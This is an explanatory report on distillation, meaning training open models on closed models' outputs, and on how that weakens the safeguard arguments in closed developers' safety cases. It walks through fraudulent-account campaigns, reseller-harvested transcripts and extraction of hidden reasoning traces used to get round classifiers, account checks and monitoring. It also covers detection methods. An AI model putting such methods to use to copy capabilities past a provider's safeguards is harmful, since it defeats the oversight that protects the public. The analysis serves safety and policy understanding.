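# Open models trained on closed models' outputs, and what they mean for closed developers' safety cases

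## What distillation is, and what a safety case for a closed model claims

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to compress large models into small ones that cost less to run, and AI companies still use it on their own models. It also works on another company's model, because anyone who can buy a model's answers can train on them.

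That possibility bears on how companies argue that their models are safe. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers' software uses the model through an interface called an API. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. After release, only the developer of a closed model can keep filtering requests, watching accounts and cutting people off. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to offer, and it often relies on those controls.

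### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A neural network that classifies images computes a probability for every class, including the wrong ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) bases its method on the information in those wrong-class probabilities. A good classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. A student model trained to reproduce these relative probabilities learns something about how the teacher model generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not contain.

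Very small probabilities have almost no influence on training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened the distribution first. The teacher computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, and the student trains at the same raised temperature to match these "soft targets". In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images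 of other digits.

The method also applies to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the usual form, in which training penalises the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's at every position in a text. Usually only a model's developer has access to these probabilities.

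### Learning from the teacher's text

Text alone turns out to be enough to work with. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, were compressing translation systems and wanted the student to match the teacher over whole sentences. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the teacher's probability of producing output $y$ from input $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ for the student's. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is then

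$$-\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

with the sum running over every possible output. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush therefore put all the teacher's weight on the one output that scored highest in a search, which leaves a single term, $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, where $\hat{y}$ is that output. In practice one trains a teacher, runs it over a set of inputs, and trains the student on the results as though a human translator had written them.

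A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000, even though this approximation looks crude. For German to English, the chosen sentence carried on average only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability. The student also ran ten times faster, partly because it didn't need the search.

An outsider who queries a closed model is in much the same position. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, note, the API of a model such as GPT-5 or Claude gives access only to generated text, and the standard method is to fine-tune (train further) an existing model on that text. The loss is

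$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbols are these:

- $\theta$ is the student's weights, the only thing that training changes.
- $D$ is the collected data: prompts $x$, each paired with the answer $y$ that the teacher returned.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs.
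- $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student would produce exactly the teacher's answer.
- $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it.

The teacher's next token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the student gives it 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to make the teacher's token more likely at each position. The formula doesn't use the teacher's internals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the older form of distillation, probability matching, reduces to ordinary fine-tuning when only sampled text is available, because the target at each position is then the one token the teacher produced.

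The outsider mostly loses efficiency. Hinton and his colleagues found that soft targets carry far more information per training example than single answers do. But Kim and Rush observed that the average of $-\log p$ over outputs sampled from the teacher is an estimate of their full, uncomputable loss, so a large enough collection of answers approaches what matching the whole distribution would give. An outsider can therefore make up for some of the missing detail by asking more questions.

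Plain fine-tuning on text has other weaknesses. The student trains only on the teacher's good answers, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, which can compound over a long answer. It also has to learn the teacher's style along with its decisions, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* treats this as a real problem for small students. Some remedies still need only text. Chen and colleagues paired each answer from GPT-5-Chat with the student's own attempt at the same prompt before training, then trained the student to prefer GPT-5-Chat's answer. Across four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this matched or beat existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other researchers fine-tune on the teacher's reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer) to improve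 the student's reasoning. A teacher can also act as a grader, and its marks then guide the student's training.

Developers have ordinary reasons to distil their own models. A large model may be best at learning from huge amounts of data but poorly suited to answering millions of customers quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which also reports large campaigns to copy the company's model Claude, acknowledges that leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models" to sell smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is also a possible safety measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists it in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) among exploratory ways to limit what a model can do. For example, a developer might distil a version that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The Forum adds that nobody yet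 knows how well such limits would hold.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Under an older approach, a company showed that it had followed a list of design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that this gave developers no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the system is safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's standard, which requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

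*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to advanced AI. Both are now standard references; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their definitions into the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UK's AI Security Institute. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts.

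The claim, which they call the objective, defines "safe enough". Their illustration defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. An argument then breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Test results, reports from outside testers and expert judgement provide evidence for the smaller claims. Finally, the case states its scope, which matters most for distillation. It must specify whether the developer will release the weights or offer access only through an API, which safeguards are in place, and what changes would require a new case. In the illustration, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, while an automated monitor flags suspected violations to staff.

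Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and her co-authors concede that there is little empirical evidence that using safety cases prevents accidents, and critics in older industries have said that safety cases can create false assurance.

### "It cannot" and "the safeguards will stop it"

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four families, two of which matter for misuse of a closed model today. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support this claim, testers work out how someone might use the model for harm if its weights were public. They then design easier stand-in tasks that any such plan would require, and show that the model fails them even after fine-tuning for those tasks.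 *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks.

The alternative is to accept that the model has the dangerous capability and argue that safeguards keep people from using it. In the 2024 framework, this is a control argument when it relies on outside restrictions and a "trustworthiness" argument when it relies on the model's own resistance to misuse. Companies combine the two, so "safeguard argument" here covers both.

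As their models improve, companies have been moving from arguing inability to arguing that their safeguards are adequate. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* just after Anthropic had switched on a stricter tier of protections for a new model. In December of that year, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though new models could pose "high" risk and would rely on a "layered safety stack". The title of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggests that by August 2026 OpenAI had little room left to argue inability on cyber risk.

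Some safeguards are properties of the model's weights, and the rest are part of the service the developer runs around them. The table draws on the Frontier Model Forum's report and the 2025 example case. The last row mentions jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes hazardous material before training | Weights |
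| Unlearning | Trains the finished model further to suppress particular knowledge | Weights |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Weights |
| Input and output classifiers | Runs separate models that check each request and answer and block harmful ones | Service |
| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious use and passes serious cases to staff | Service |
| Account checks and tiered access | Verifies customers and reserves riskier abilities for vetted ones | Service |
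| Bans and reports to the authorities | Suspends or closes accounts after repeated suspicious requests | Service |
| Jailbreak bounties and patching | Pays for reports of jailbreaks, then retrains the model and the classifiers on them | Both |

How would a developer show that all this is enough? The example case by Clymer and colleagues measures safeguards in time. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past them, and the developer records how long it takes, adding a penalty for each account that a ban would have cost. Let $E(r)$ be the time needed to get $r$ requests through, and let a would-be attacker send $Q$ requests per unit of time to an unprotected model. Then

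$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success, for a given time invested, without and with safeguards. Put in words, an attacker facing safeguards can reach the same chance of success but needs $E(r)$ longer to do it. Experts estimate how long novices are willing to persist, and the developer calculates how many would give up. The risk that the model adds is the expected damage with the protected model on offer, minus the expected damage had the developer offered no model at all.

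The developer also commits to correcting the deployment within a month of seeing risk approach its threshold, if necessary by restricting access. In one simulation, a jailbreak appeared that defeated all the safeguards, and risk crossed the threshold three months later, so a month was fast enough. The paper describes its simulation model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but the model's structure shows what a safeguard argument depends on.

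Distillation affects several parts of a closed model's safety case. Someone running a student on their own machine does not pass through the provider's classifiers or account checks, so those safeguards do not delay them as intended. If the student's weights are public, the provider cannot restrict access to it. The student also does not inherit the teacher's weights. Anthropic asserts that unauthorised copies are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, though its post gives no measurements.

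Distillation weakens an inability argument less than a safeguard argument, because an inability argument already assumes that the weights are public. If the teacher cannot do the harm even then, a weaker student presumably cannot either. The safeguard argument in the 2025 example claims, among other things, that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one specified pathway, and that the safeguards will stay in place because no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. Training a student would not make the second claim false, since it leaves the teacher's safeguards in place. The 2024 framework lists, among the assumptions a developer may need to justify, that companies with permission to fine-tune a model will follow its terms of service.

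The safeguard argument therefore assumes that people can reach the dangerous capability only through the service. If a student model trained on the service's answers acquires enough of that capability, the harm that the safety case rules out could happen even if every safeguard in the table works as designed.

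## Which open models were trained on closed models' outputs

Researchers have since 2023 published models trained on closed models' outputs. In the earliest cases, the developers disclosed which closed model they had used. Since 2025, most of the important cases have been accusations by American AI companies and the US government against Chinese companies that release some of the most capable open-weight models. The accusers hold most of the evidence, so outsiders can check only parts of it.

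### Students whose makers named the teacher

| Student | Teacher | Training data | Starting model | What the makers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (Stanford University, March 2023) | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 52,000 instructions with answers | Meta's LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Data, code and, later, the changes to LLaMA's weights |
| Vicuna (LMSYS, a group of university researchers, March 2023) | ChatGPT | About 70,000 conversations | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | Code and the changes to LLaMA's weights |
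| Orca (Microsoft, June 2023) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4 | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | A paper; later, the weights of a successor, Orca 2 |
| s1 (Stanford and others, early 2025) | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 questions with reasoning traces | Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Weights, data and code |
| R1 distillations (DeepSeek, January 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, itself open-weight | About 800,000 examples | Six Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Weights |

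Alpaca's makers trained it on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They started with 175 tasks written by people and used text-davinci-003 to generate similar tasks and answer them, which cost less than $500. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. But they published the examples, so anyone could train on them without an OpenAI account.

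The Vicuna team trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it didn't have to query a model itself. To train Orca, Microsoft's researchers asked the two OpenAI models to explain their answers step by step and used the explanations as training data. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor, so Orca is a poor example of an outsider copying a model against its provider's wishes.

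By 2025 researchers were most interested in reasoning traces. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Gemini's worked answers. DeepSeek used the same method with far more data for its six R1 distillations. It trained them on the outputs of R1, whose weights it had just released under a licence that expressly allows others to train on its outputs. Training on R1's outputs didn't bypass a closed model's safeguards, unless R1 was itself trained on a closed model's outputs.

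### The dispute over DeepSeek

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. According to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to ban accounts it suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated. Early in 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

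DeepSeek had already addressed this in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with the reviewers' questions and the company's replies. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train V3, the model it built R1 on, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that other groups had reproduced the method well enough to suggest DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

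Both companies could be telling the truth. DeepSeek denied only that it copied OpenAI's reasoning examples into R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees of collecting outputs, which DeepSeek could have used in other models or at other stages of training.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a more specific claim in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US companies' models, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

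DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so two of the listed models came out too late to have been used to train either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Both dates also fall outside the period the agencies give. At most three of the twelve models were on sale when R1 came out: GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a smaller version, depending on what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini".

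Read charitably, the agencies' list may use the names R1 and V3 to include later versions, since DeepSeek revised R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 for the rest of that year. A late version of V3 could have learned from GPT-5, though the January 2025 version of R1 could not have. The release dates also weaken the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of data acquired through distillation. That figure is for the original V3, which is older than at least nine of the twelve alleged teachers. DeepSeek may still have trained the original V3 on outputs from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the list is not good evidence that it did.

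### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September the company followed with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which gives these figures:

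| Company and model family | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, saved at least some of the answers and extracted reasoning traces for training |
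| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some of its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8; had Claude clean and grade training data |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ran its users' saved sessions through Claude to produce training data |

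Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total, although the periods differ too much for a strict comparison. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. The September figure for Alibaba is five times as large and covers an overlapping period. Either Alibaba's traffic rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic later traced more accounts to the company.

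An exchange did not necessarily become a training example. When Moonshot passed a customer's request to Claude, the customer received the answer, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But even if only one percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges became training examples, that would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number in DeepSeek's own R1 distillations.

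In February, Anthropic said it had identified who was behind the accounts from matching IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

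This kind of evidence is good for showing who had access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it could ban the accounts regardless of what their owners did with the answers. Showing that a company trained a model on the answers requires more evidence, and for this Anthropic relies mostly on the pattern of requests: very large numbers of near-identical prompts, aimed at the skills a developer would most want to copy. The September report is more direct in places, describing pipelines that turned Claude's reasoning traces into fine-tuning data.

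Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to examine the logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in February it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Its claims have some support from rivals. OpenAI has accused two of the same companies, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The White House repeated the general charge in an April memo, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The weight of government statements is hard to judge because the agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but contain no logs or data samples.

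The Chinese government rejects all of these accusations. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the September accusations had no factual or legal basis, called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, and accused the US of double standards (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry also dismissed the accusations, but its reply did not address the claims about individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for that paper in June.

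### Kimi K3

Moonshot was accused of using distillation to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026, and American officials soon threatened an investigation and sanctions. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charge lacked evidence and did not account for how short the gap between American and Chinese releases had become (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Some researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

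In September the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release. That is very little time to train a large model from scratch, though a company could fine-tune a nearly finished one. MiniMax quickly switched targets in the earlier campaign, which suggests that these companies can start collecting data from a new model right away.

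Anthropic's September report does not support the agencies' claim. Anthropic says that the campaigns it attributed to Chinese companies targeted its Opus models. In one ten-day period that it details, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, and the "vast majority" went to Opus. Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases it describes involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable that it recounts is one that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have other sources, and Anthropic can only describe what it detected. But Anthropic, which runs Fable 5, supports the weaker claim that Moonshot trained on Opus, and it does not say which Kimi models benefited.

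OpenAI added its own accusation on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models that began in the first week of July. OpenAI tied a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence for the connection. Tom's Hardware reports that activity started at a low volume and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests, not all of which necessarily succeeded. K3 had already been released by then, so the operators can't have used anything they obtained on those two days to train the original K3. Part of Anthropic's May-to-July count for Moonshot must also come from after the release.

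The traces could have gone into a later model. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays an October report by The Information, a technology news site, in which unnamed sources said that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. The Information described the sources as having direct knowledge of the matter, which would make their claims rare evidence about training itself. But International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to confirm the claims.

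### Buying conversations

A company can also train on a closed model's answers without querying the model itself. The Vicuna team used conversations that ChatGPT users had posted for free. Other developers buy them. Many people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude reach it through resellers. Anthropic says that some resellers save their customers' conversations, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts to AI developers.

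According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts and used them in its distillation pipeline. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since a reseller could also make money from customers who want American models.

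These sales make account records a less reliable measure of copying. The provider's logs show many separate customers asking ordinary questions for their own purposes, and may never show the eventual buyer. The 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's table therefore overstate how much text became training data in some cases and leave out purchased data in others.

### Testing the student for signs of its teacher

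Open weights give outsiders another way to investigate. Anyone can measure how probable a published model finds a given text, and a student should find its teacher's text unusually probable. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, turned this into a test. One of the co-authors works at OpenAI. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and score each answer as follows:

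$$f = -\big(\ell_S(x, y) - \ell_R(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is a candidate teacher's answer to prompt $x$, and $\ell_S$ is the suspected student's average loss ($-\log p$) per token on that answer. The reference $R$ is an earlier model from the student's family, ideally one that was not trained on any candidate's outputs. If the reference's loss on an answer is 1.2 and the suspected student's is 0.9, the score is 0.3, so the student has moved towards that candidate. The candidate with the highest scores is the likely teacher.

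The comparison with the older model matters because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. Choosing among four candidates by the student's loss alone, they never identified the right teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. When they subtracted the older model's loss, they identified the right teacher for all 19.

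The test is harder to apply to real models because it assumes one teacher, used in the last stage of training, whereas the agencies accuse some companies of learning from a dozen. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also notes that an investigator may have no copy of the student from before distillation, and that later training can change the traces a teacher left. Using a reference model that had already learned from the same teacher would hide that teacher's influence.

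Other researchers look at writing style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers and asked leading models to name each text's developer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, they were right at most 35 percent of the time, which the researchers say is "perhaps due to distillation". Kimi K3's texts were usually mistaken for Claude's, and those by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

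The result for K3 fits the claim that Moonshot trained on Claude, although it cannot distinguish Fable from Opus. The result for Qwen fits less well. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude, but the next version's prose resembles GPT's. The agencies say Alibaba also trained on GPT-5, and a company could train on one model for coding and another for prose, in which case short stories would be poor evidence of where the coding skill came from.

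Style is also weak evidence when a test offers few possible answers. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained an attribution method on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. The method correctly attributed two models trained on GPT's outputs to GPT, even though one had started from Qwen and the other from Llama. It also attributed text from Grok-4.7, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and from four open-weight models (A.X-K2, K-EXAONE-2.0, Motif-3 and Solar-Open2) to GPT most often. But it could choose only among three families, so it would have matched a model to one of them even if the model had been trained on none of their outputs. There is better evidence for Grok, because Musk answered "Partly" when asked in a California federal court whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok.

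### Students of students

The Qwen family may also include a case of indirect copying. Among the candidates that Rawat and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. If Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs, and DeepSeek trained R1 on a closed model's outputs, QwQ-32B would have inherited something from the closed model even if Alibaba never queried it. Both steps are uncertain, since Rawat and colleagues present their findings on released models as evidence of potential relationships, and DeepSeek denies training R1 on a closed model's outputs.

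Other chains are easier to document. The s1 team replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with R1's and released the result as s1.1. Many groups have further trained DeepSeek's six R1 distillations. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* used such models as test cases because their ancestry is public.

American developers also train on Chinese models' outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that American companies disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi to train its model Inkling. If Moonshot trained that version of Kimi on Claude's outputs, some of what Inkling learned came from Claude, and neither Thinking Machines nor Anthropic would necessarily know.

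Rawat and colleagues wanted to experiment on pairs of models in which neither had already learned from the other, but they found that modern models' ancestries were too entangled to be sure. They settled mainly on models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit copying between them. Musk's testimony suggests that this assumption is not safe either. To list every open-weight model descended from its own, a provider would need to know each student's teachers, and those teachers' teachers, and most developers do not publish that information.

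## How much skill a student gains

A provider can tell from its logs how many answers a company collected, but not how much the company's model improved. That depends on what the student could already do, which questions it trained on, and whether the answers included the teacher's reasoning. In 2023 the best evidence suggested that students learned little more than their teacher's style. Students have since learned more than that from reasoning traces, at least for problems with checkable answers.

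### Students that copied the style

Several teams claimed in early 2023 that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Vicuna's makers put their model at 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT. The training data was up to 150 million tokens of already public ChatGPT conversations, most of them from ShareGPT.

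About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and more data didn't help. On Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, the largest student scored 20 before imitation and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

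The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agreed only slightly more often, at 83 percent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but nearly everything it wrote was wrong. Crowd workers who lacked expertise or time to check missed such errors. GPT-4 showed much the same bias when the researchers used it as a judge. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the human comparison didn't cover coding, a skill the students had failed to gain.

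Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use the abilities it already has. On this view, a student can't absorb ChatGPT's knowledge from a dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than its pretraining data, and training it on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

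Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the students only on those. The 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 17 to 22, closing about a third of the gap. This suggests that a company that wants one skill, dangerous or not, needs far less data than one that wants a general substitute, and that a stronger student gains more from the same data.

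### Copying the working

The student models of 2023 learned mostly from finished answers, which can leave out almost all the work that produced them. In one contest problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to count the pile sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can always win. The answer is 809, but a student trained to reply "809" would learn almost nothing it could use on the next problem.

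The model s1, trained on Gemini's reasoning traces, solved this problem by working through small piles. It found that the player to move loses at 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 counters, identified that the gaps alternate between 2 and 3, and added the two counts of such sizes, 404 and 405. Fine-tuning on traces adjusts the student at every token, so it trains the student in each of these steps.

The 32-billion-parameter students in the table all come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the "before" scores are from the ordinary version of that model. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 70 percent. The figures come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues,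 2025), which takes some of them from other developers' reports.

| Model | Traces used for training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (before) | None | 26.7 | – | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 from R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B distillation | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6 or 58.3 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
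| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | – | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | – | 79.8 | 70.0 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Muennighoff and colleagues report two AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek's student that differ by about four problems, and they don't explain why. They warn that the same model can score differently when it runs on a different number of processors, because a tiny numerical change early in a long trace can lead to a different answer. Small differences in AIME scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is more skilled than another.

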